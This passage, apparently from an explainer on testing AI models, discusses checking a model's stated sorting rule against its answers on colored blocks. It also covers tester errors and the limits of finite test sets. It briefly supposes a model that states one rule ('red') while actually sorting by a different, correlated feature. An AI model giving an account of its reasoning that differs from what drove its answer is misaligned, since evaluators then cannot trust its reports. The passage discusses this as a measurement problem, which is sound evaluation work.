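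Checking whether the model's stated rule matches its answer catches this kind of failure, and in Beger and colleagues' study the two matched more than 90% of the time. But a match shows only that the stated rule could have produced the answer. A model could say "red" and sort by another feature that picks out the same blocks. To detect this, the tester would have to think of that feature and find a block that is red but lacks it, or has it but isn't red, or else examine the model's internal workings.

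The tester's mistakes also affect the scores. A tester who misclassified the blue block with the red top would take a point off a model that sorted it correctly.

A test also cannot cover every future item. Even if the model sorts all eight blocks correctly, we still don't know where it would put the ninth, which is half red.
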